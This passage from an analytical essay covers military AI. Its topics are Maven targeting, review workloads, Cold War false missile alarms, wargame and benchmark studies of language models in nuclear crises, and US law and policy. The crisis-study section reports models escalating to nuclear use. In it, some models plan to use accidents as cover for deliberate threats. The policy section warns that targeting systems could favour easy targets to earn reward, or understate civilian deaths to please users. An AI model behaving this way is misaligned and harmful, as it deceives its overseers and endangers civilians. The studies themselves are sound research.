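Maven was also out of use for part of the "after" period. The boxes it drew on the video flickered because it assessed each frame separately, and they distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using it. Kraus writes that special operators disconnected the software, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after a contractor had helped them use it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so researchers cannot exclude the strikes that did not involve it from the comparison.

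A different choice of dates reverses the trend in deaths per strike. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives earlier Airwars totals by presidency. Under Bush and Obama, there were 67 strikes and ground operations and at least 59 civilian deaths, or 0.88 per action. In Trump's first term, there were 276 actions and at least 134 civilian deaths, or 0.49 per action. The minimum death toll more than doubled in this comparison too, although the average per action fell.

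The Somalia data are therefore good evidence that a campaign with more strikes killed more civilians, but they provide little evidence about how Maven affected the accuracy of each strike. Shabibi is right that they do not show AI reducing harm, but so much else changed that they could not have shown a modest reduction even if there had been one.

Later figures will not settle the question. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

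### The van at Barisha

A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to a wrong decision. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

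The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The Pentagon maintains that they were enemy combatants who ignored warning shots.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined the military's confidential report, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. The van turned onto the road to the compound and drove 165 metres towards American troops, who did nothing in that time to ward it off. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres ahead of it. The driver, travelling at 15 miles per hour on an unlit road, had two or three seconds to react before the strike. NPR found no evidence beyond the troops' split-second assessment that the men were fighters. Investigators did not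 contact Barakat and could not establish that the van held weapons, although a pilot had taken an explosion after the strike as a sign of them.

NPR's article does not mention AI, and the evidence for Maven's part in the attack is Manson's reporting. If that reporting is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The label "vehicle" does not show who is inside, and the people who had to judge that did so within about a minute. Better detection gave them one more life-and-death decision in the middle of a raid. It also gave them extra warning, which could have saved American lives if the van had carried attackers. At 15 miles per hour, the van took about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres, which was enough time to warn the driver and for the driver to respond.

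### Whether speed spares civilians

Supporters of AI targeting argue that better information prevents strikes like the one at Barisha. Maven was not involved in the 2021 Kabul strike that killed ten civilians, but Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team believed AI analysis of the drone's video would have saved them. According to NZ Herald, the IDF has said that its own tools have, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Speed can also save civilians when a force destroys a launcher before it fires on a city.

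Software that can recognise a child near a target could prevent a death. But Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, an early Maven contractor, found finer categories too difficult and settled for "people" and "vehicles". A model limited to those categories cannot help a commander distinguish a fighter from a farmer. The models have since improved, but more accurate labelling of objects such as lorries is not evidence of fewer civilian deaths.

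Total deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike, so a gain in precision can be too small to offset an increase in strikes. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall from 0.39 to 0.16 to keep the toll at 25. A force that strikes ten times as many targets, as CSIS says Maven made possible in Iran, must cut the harm per strike by 90 per cent to keep total harm the same. None of the evidence from Gaza, Somalia or Iran shows an improvement of that size.

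This calculation assumes that the additional strikes would not have happened otherwise. If a force would attack the same 1,000 targets anyway, doing so in one day instead of ten adds no strikes and might shorten the war. In Iran, however, American forces nearly exhausted their target list and the fighting continued. The rules governing strikes also matter. A critic quoted by NZ Herald argues that deaths in Gaza rose because Israel combined faster targeting with a higher tolerance for civilian casualties.

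Armed forces could test the claim properly if they recorded which strikes used AI. Without that record, nobody can compare civilian deaths in strikes with and without AI. After an American air strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024, a Central Command spokesperson told Airwars there was no indication AI had been used, but then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among the 85 for which its chief technology officer had credited Maven.

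A commander also decides how to use the time that software saves. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) reports on a four-day US Air Force experiment in which AI sped up operators' decisions about targets and reduced their mental workload. If software cuts the preparation of a target file from two hours to one, staff can prepare twice as many files or spend the saved hour checking each one. More checking could lower the number of deaths per strike, while doubling the number of files would probably raise total deaths.

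### What a commander can change

A cap on approvals protects the time available for each review. Ten people on 12-hour shifts who spend 30 minutes on each target can review 240 a day. The cap should count rejections too, so that time spent on a doubtful case does not shorten the other reviews. But if 1,000 targets are waiting, 760 will not be reviewed on the first day, and some may be launchers that will move or fire before anyone reviews them. Commanders may also treat 240 as a quota and fill it with weak targets.

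Adding reviewers keeps the pace up. Giving 1,000 targets half an hour each takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 people. That is few compared with Maven's 100,000 users, but experienced analysts and military lawyers take years to train, and a force that wants them on the first day of a war has to pay for them in peacetime. People borrowed from other jobs will make more mistakes. Extra reviewers are also little use if they all read the same outdated record, as they might have done before the strike on the school in Minab.

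Sorting targets by risk makes better use of existing staff. The ten tireless reviewers have 14,400 minutes for their 1,000 targets. If they spend 6 minutes on each of 850 isolated radars and launchers, they have 62 minutes for each of the 150 targets near homes. But the sort relies on the record under review, so a school listed as a barracks might get the short check. Staff should therefore sort by facts they can confirm separately, such as the distance to the nearest houses. They should also give a random sample of the low-risk group the full review, and lengthen the short check if that sample turns up errors.

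A slower campaign needs no extra staff. The same ten people on shifts could give all 1,000 targets half an hour each in a little over four days. The enemy would use those days to disperse, repair its air defences and keep shooting, so delay can lead to the deaths of soldiers and of civilians on the attacker's side. Delay does much less harm when the target is a bridge or a warehouse, which cannot move. It also does less harm when the additional targets contribute little to winning. Manson recalls the former defence secretary Jim Mattis remarking that "targetry is no substitute for strategy".

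For most campaigns, commanders should start with sorting because it takes the fewest resources. They should then set a minimum review for each group of targets and approve only as many targets each day as the available reviewers can examine to that standard. Troops under fire need an exception, since they cannot wait half an hour for help. Commanders should make these decisions before the war, when nobody is yet demanding more targets, and have the system log how long each file stays open and which sources the reviewer consults. If the median review time for targets near homes falls from 60 minutes to 20, they should shorten the next day's list.

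## Using AI advice in a crisis between states

A force that checks every target carefully can still end up in an unwanted war if its government misjudges what a rival is doing. In a crisis, leaders must judge whether the other side is attacking, preparing to attack or only protecting itself. A mistake can lead to escalation, in which one side makes the conflict more intense or widens its scope. American and Soviet warning computers produced false alarms several times during the Cold War, and officers caught the errors. Their reasons for doubting the computers are relevant again because staffs now use language models to help interpret an enemy's intent.

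### How a wrong assessment can start or widen a war

In the simplest case, a sensor or computer gives a false warning of an attack and a government retaliates. Experts in a US–China security dialogue have described a newer version, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). An AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, and the other country's leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a government had ordered it.

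A government can also detect a real event and misread its purpose. Suppose a false alarm leads one country to send bomber crews to their aircraft and start the engines, so that the bombers aren't destroyed on the ground. Its rival's satellites show bombers with their engines running, which would also happen at the start of an attack.

Each side may then respond to the other's response. Suppose a false report of 10 aircraft leads one country to launch 12, and each side keeps launching 1.2 times as many aircraft as it sees. After ten rounds, one of them will be launching 62 (10 × 1.2¹⁰). If each side launched 0.8 times as many, the number would fall to about 1. A small difference in the rules for responding can determine whether the reaction to a false report shrinks or grows. Automation shortens the time available to find the mistake. Ten rounds take ten hours if staffs spend an hour on each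 response, but ten minutes if linked systems take a minute.

The flight time of nuclear missiles limits how long leaders have to respond to an attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one fired from a submarine may take much less. Officers have to detect the launch, confirm it and reach the president within that time, and the president has to decide what to do in the time that remains.

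### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The American alarms are the best documented because two senators, Hart and Goldwater, investigated them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and radars on the ground then looked for the missile itself. NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers.

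Ambiguous signals were routine. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, roughly two a week, and another 3,703 about other events. None of the detections was an attack. The staff therefore got constant practice in doubting the system, which people working with a more reliable machine don't get.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass missile attack. Someone had loaded a test disk into the live system by mistake, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, which adds that NORAD officials recognised the error within three minutes. Ten fighters took off and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert, according to The Harvard Crimson's *how likely is accidental nuclear war*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski,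 President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to phone Carter when the warning turned out to be false. Test data are meant to resemble an attack, so the display would have offered few clues. The warning had to be checked against the sensors, because the radars would not have detected any missiles.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip randomly turned some zeros into 2s. *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), the Defense Secretary's memo to Carter, gives the timing of the longest incident, on 3 June.

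| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | Officers end the conference called to assess the threat |
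| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for concluding within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers when they should all have had the same data. The first reason was the strongest. Personnel could check it because data from the sensors for detecting submarine-launched missiles reached every command post without passing through the faulty equipment.

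The staff still had trouble stopping the response to the alarm. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling that conference also signaled Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. Closing the incident took 33 minutes, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to arrive.

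Three days later the same fault sent the bomber crews to their aircraft again. NORAD had been running the system in its earlier configuration to reproduce the error, but a program installed to block false messages did not work. NORAD then switched to a backup computer and built a separate site for tests. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed the system's wider shortcomings to poor management and unsuitable computers.

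Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because the human part of the system had corrected the mechanical part. That is fair, since starting a bomber's engines is a long way from ordering it to attack. But the officers were working in peacetime, and in a crisis the same alarm would have been more convincing. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that its equipment sent false data two or three times a year. Suppose officers put the chance of a real attack at 1 per cent a year in peacetime, but at 10 per cent in one particularly tense week, when they would expect about 0.048 false messages (2.5 ÷ 52). If a real attack would always produce a warning, the chance that a warning is real, before anyone checks the sensors, is:

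In peacetime: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 2.5) ≈ 0.4 per cent

In the tense week: 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.048) ≈ 68 per cent

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is less well documented, and most of what outsiders know comes from interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, gave years later. A new satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov reported a false alarm because he distrusted the system, had no confirmation from ground radars, and thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His reasoning about the number of missiles was a guess about American strategy, and it would have been wrong if the United States had launched a small attack.

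In each country, officers could compare the warning with information that didn't come from the faulty equipment. A language model that merged four conflicting displays into one summary could have hidden the conflict. But software was also part of the remedy in 1980, when NORAD added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the input data.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in crises by having the models act as governments or as advisers to them. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), ran wargames among invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The models tested are now old, so the study matters mainly because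 later researchers built on it.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis scenario, without nuclear options, a comparison that other studies lack. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between the kinds of people they were meant to represent or face.

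In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, the program simulated an accident by replacing one side's choice with a more violent one, and it notified only that side of the change.

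At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

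The last column covers three all-out wars. Gemini chose one, while GPT-5.2 reached the other two because the program's accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the top of the scale. The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, which may explain part of it. A test without time pressure could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a real emergency.

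*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, is the largest recent study. It tested eight American and Chinese models by asking them to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country being advised, asked each question five times with the options in random order, and collected 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the three options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force.

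The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of these responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent (42 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2) the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked such a model only once would not see that it might give an entirely different answer the next time. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

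The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the wording did. On average, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real policy differences, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. But if the same pattern appeared in predictions, an analyst who asked what North Korea was about to do might get an overly alarming answer.

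### Why models escalate

The models drew their firmest line at all-out war instead of at the first use of nuclear weapons. One likely reason, suggested by Payne, is that their training text includes work by Cold War strategists who treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Another suggestion is that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Neither idea is easy to test from outside the companies that built the models.

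Later training can make a model more restrained. Developers reward the model for answers that human raters consider helpful and harmless, and Payne thinks this may explain GPT-5.2's caution in games without a deadline. If so, the training made escalation less likely but did not rule it out.

The wording of prompts can also affect models' choices. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Models repeated both ideas when explaining their moves. Jensen and colleagues tested wording more directly by telling models that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

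The rules of Payne's game also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession would usually lose territory. Real leaders can gain from compromise, and they have voters, allies and families to think about.

Repetition explains some of the difference between nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games and in 2 per cent of the benchmark's responses. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 separate choices by the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). A small risk in each decision would add up in the same way over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the stories and the way each side reacted to the other,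 though the two studies also used mostly different models.

### Do the games tell us anything about real decisions?

Critics can object that a model told to play a ruthless premier will write like one, which is little evidence of how it would advise a worried official. This objection weakens Payne's results more than the benchmark's, because Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations and gave the models no personality to act out. But staff will give real tools a role too, such as adviser to an admiral, and will describe the crisis in their own alarmed words.

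Games may also reward dramatic moves, as Payne's rules did. The benchmark had no score or winner, and its models threatened nuclear force much less often than Payne's, though still regularly. But its multiple-choice format left out consulting allies, sending a private message and asking for more information. When the researchers repeated some of the escalation questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

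The benchmark also cannot show that models are more aggressive than people, because no experts answered its questions. People escalate in games too. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider describes wargames in which human players received a cyber weapon against an enemy's nuclear command system. The players overestimated the weapon even though the rules warned that its effects were uncertain, and this made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most prone to this mistake. Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, fears that inexperienced leaders will trust AI in the same way, especially when it promises an easy victory, but accepts that AI could improve early warning and reduce the influence of fear, anger and fatigue.

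The strongest objection is that no state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Payne, and Jensen and colleagues, both stress that they are not proposing this. They are concerned that a model may shape the assessments and options that reach the person who decides. The experiments on reviewing recommendations showed that people defer most when they can't check the advice, and a president has very little time to check an assessment of an enemy's intentions. A crisis can also become a war through many smaller decisions, such as moving a fleet or jamming a satellite, long before anyone considers nuclear weapons.

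Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that a model's advice can change with the deadline, the country, the wording and chance, which is reason enough not to rely on a single answer. They are poor evidence of how likely an AI-assisted war is.

### Safeguards during a crisis

Independent confirmation did the most to show that the 1980 alarms were false. Hart and Goldwater call the combination of heat-detecting satellites and radars a critical feature of the warning system, because a single cause is unlikely to produce false readings in both. The system flagged about 98 possible threats a year. If an independent second sensor wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of them, a false warning would get past both sensors about once in ten years. As with the two Patriot batteries in 2003, agreement is weak evidence if both reports pass through the same faulty computer, or if two language models were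 given the same reports. Leaders should be able to see the sensor data, or hear from someone who has seen it, without going through the model that wrote the assessment.

Commanders can gain time by choosing first steps they can undo. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any sign of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. The comparison takes a little longer and would mean losing aircraft if the attack were real, so it suits a country whose remaining forces could still retaliate. The change also had to avoid the opposite error, and the Defense Secretary told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

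Staff who consult a language model can use the benchmark's methods to test its advice by asking the question five times, changing the order of the options, swapping the two countries and removing the deadline. If the recommendation changes, they should tell the leader. The list of options should always include waiting for more information and offering a concession. Better instructions might also make a model more cautious, since wording can make some models more aggressive, but staff would have to test this before a crisis.

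Hotlines let one government tell another that an event was an accident, but the other government may not believe it. In Payne's games, only the side that had suffered an accident knew about it, and some models planned to use their own accidents as cover for deliberate threats. A real government might suspect a caller of doing the same, so the caller should offer something the other side can check, such as the recall of the aircraft involved. The two sides also need to agree in advance which incidents to report and who will answer the calls.

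Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who decide how to respond. Everyone they asked agreed, although they found little formal study of the question. The reasoning is that the two jobs involve different considerations and people would do both under enormous pressure. The same separation makes sense for software. If one program estimates the threat and recommends the response, a mistake in the estimate carries over into the recommendation, which can then look like further evidence of a threat. The warning staff should finish their assessment before anyone asks a model for military options.

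### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made a statement of this kind, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. These statements are political, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it easy to reject the idea of an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it.

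Xi and President Trump returned to the subject in Washington in September 2026. The Chinese account of their meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", as Lonergan reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

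The agreement leaves unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Lonergan adds that the arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them, and judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. By that standard, they are useful even if neither side gives up any technology.

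The 2024 wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 3 June 1980, people controlled that decision, but a chip sent them reports of missiles that did not exist. A government could likewise keep its promise and still give its president an unchecked assessment written by a language model. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) makes the related argument that human launch authority needs "operational safeguards" to mean anything. Governments could promise, for example, to confirm every warning with two kinds of sensor, or to keep language models out of the system that carries warnings to leaders. Both promises would be hard to verify without revealing secrets, but a government could adopt either one unilaterally for its own safety.

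Agreements on nuclear weapons have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and that spring's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House thinks AI may be an easier subject for cooperation, and argues that the technology's pace is less of an obstacle than people suppose because armed forces take years to adopt new tools. Maven's rapid growth in 2026 is a reason to doubt that adoption is always so slow. Nuclear command systems may change more slowly, but the officers who brief a president can start using a language model as soon as they have access to it.

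## Rules on human judgement and who answers for an error

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the rules for ordinary air strikes are much older. The law of war places duties on the people who plan and approve an attack, whatever software they use. When a strike goes wrong, an investigator therefore has to find out what those people knew and did.

### What the law requires before an attack

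Most of the relevant rules are in a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Suppose software recommends a strike on a warehouse that may hold missiles. The planners must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property, so they must do everything feasible to verify what is in the warehouse. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Another look is feasible if a drone is free and the warehouse poses no immediate threat, but it may not be if a crew is already loading a missile for launch. If doubt remains about a building that civilians normally use, such as a house or a school, the treaty requires planners to presume that it is not in military use.

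Forces must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and may not attack if the harm would be excessive. The law contains no formula for this. Software can estimate that a strike will kill four people next door, but a person has to judge whether destroying the missiles justifies those deaths. Finally, as Hudson points out, forces must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or the attack would be unlawful.

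A signature approving a strike does not show that anyone verified the target. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, Human Rights Watch argues that these legal duties presuppose a person with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. An officer who sees only a label, a coordinate and a casualty estimate is applying the law to information they cannot check. If an estimate of four deaths comes from an old population map and 40 people now live next door, the officer may weigh the figures conscientiously and still approve an unlawful attack.

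A short review can be lawful. Analysts who have watched an isolated radar for weeks may need only seconds to confirm that it is still there. The harder case is a force that has no time because its own commanders set the pace. Human Rights Watch argues that a force should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, not a court's, but it sensibly distinguishes an enemy missile about to launch from a target list whose deadline the attacker chose. Commanders could answer that surprise and speed also protect their own troops, so a court would have to ask whether they could have prepared the checks before the war.

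### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary, so a ship's gun can fire at incoming missiles by itself while a drone crew approves each shot. The directive therefore does not guarantee a human in the loop. No statute clearly does either, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the two armed services committees in a June letter.

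The directive covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets a person has selected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out software that now strongly influences lethal decisions. A missile that chooses its own target on arrival falls under the directive, but the program that recommended where to send it does not. Such a program limits human judgement by discarding some options before a person chooses among the rest. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think officials have neglected these programs because they assume that a system that only advises preserves human judgement.

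Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe faults that an approving officer would struggle to notice. If developers reward a system for confirmed targets, it may learn to prioritize unimportant ones that are easy to confirm. A model that has learned to please its users may understate the civilian deaths a strike would cause. Researchers have seen such faults in experiments with commercial models, so the memo is evidence that they could occur in targeting, but it does not show that they have.

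They would extend the directive to decision-support systems and name one person accountable for each engagement that uses one. People would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and lawyers would review the software before use, as they do a new weapon. Reviewing every stage would not necessarily take longer than one long check at the end. Five minutes at each of six stages adds up to half an hour, and someone would look at the image, the record and the ranking before software merges them.

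The gap is in the Pentagon's AI policy. The law of war already requires planners to verify every target, however they found it. Closing the gap would still help, because this general duty does not specify what programmers should log or how many reviewers commanders should assign.

The effect of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy on the directive is less clear. Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) that the strategy memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. However, the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the directive as current policy, and the House committee that oversees the Pentagon has proposed revising it, which would make little sense if it had lapsed. The memo probably changed priorities without cancelling the directive. The confusion supports an expert's point in Small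 Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress.

### The 2027 defence bill and the September hearing

Each chamber of Congress put rules on military AI into its version of the annual defence bill this summer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research centre, told the magazine this would be a "big change". Planners now ask software what to attack and with which weapons. That work used to involve many specialists, who checked one another.

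The Senate's version of the defense bill sets its own standard, "ultimate human responsibility", which comes from a provision by Senator Mark Kelly (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) sets out the requirements. A commander or operator would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the weapon's "operational context". The rules would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would also have to test systems in realistic conditions, train staff to question and override them, and keep a central record of failures. Autonomous weapons could not use lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and the Pentagon could not waive that ban.

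The House and Senate differ mainly on who would control the wording. The House would have the Pentagon write most of the details into its own directive, which the Pentagon could later revise. The Senate would put more of them into law, where they would be harder to weaken or update. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight, told the magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improves.

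Neither version specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs, a gap that Just Security finds in all the Senate proposals behind these rules. An officer could understand a weapon's operational context without knowing that the target record is ten years old. The Senate's record of failures might also omit a strike like the one on the school in Minab, where the databases reportedly carried warnings that the information was old, because the software would have worked and people might not report an AI failure. None of the Senate proposals systematically requires an assessment, before forces use an AI system, of the harm it could do to civilians. Leaders of both chambers have to agree on a single text, usually in December or January, and any of these provisions could change or disappear before it becomes law.

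Members of Congress have had little information of their own. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). Kelly complained that Congress had set no clear legal framework for lethal uses of AI. Both may be right, since a human can be in the loop even if no law defines what that person must do.

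On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but cannot pass bills, held a hearing on these questions, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The witness list included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir who could have said how long reviewers take and how often they refuse, so the hearing did not test this warning against the military's own data.

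### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict how armed forces use its software. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". According to Human Rights Watch, he then signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products.

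According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the Pentagon's position is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A commander cannot phone a company in the middle of a battle to ask what its contract means. The democratic argument is that voters can remove a government but not a software company's directors. However, a company may know of weaknesses in its model that a customer does not, and no business has to sell its product for every legal purpose. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit when few laws deal with military AI.

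The courts have divided over the government's response. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California and called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or bar military contractors from unrelated business with it.

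Anthropic had also filed a separate, narrower case in Washington, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). In late September the appeals court there upheld the Pentagon's label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was considering its options. The Washington judges were not reviewing Lin's decision, so their ruling did not simply overturn it.

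Neither result would add a check to an ordinary target file. Anthropic's red line concerned weapons that act with no human involvement, and American forces reportedly used Claude within Maven to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in Iran. Contractual limits can take effect faster than a law, but they bind only one supplier's product, and by June the Pentagon was also using Grok in Maven.

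### International talks
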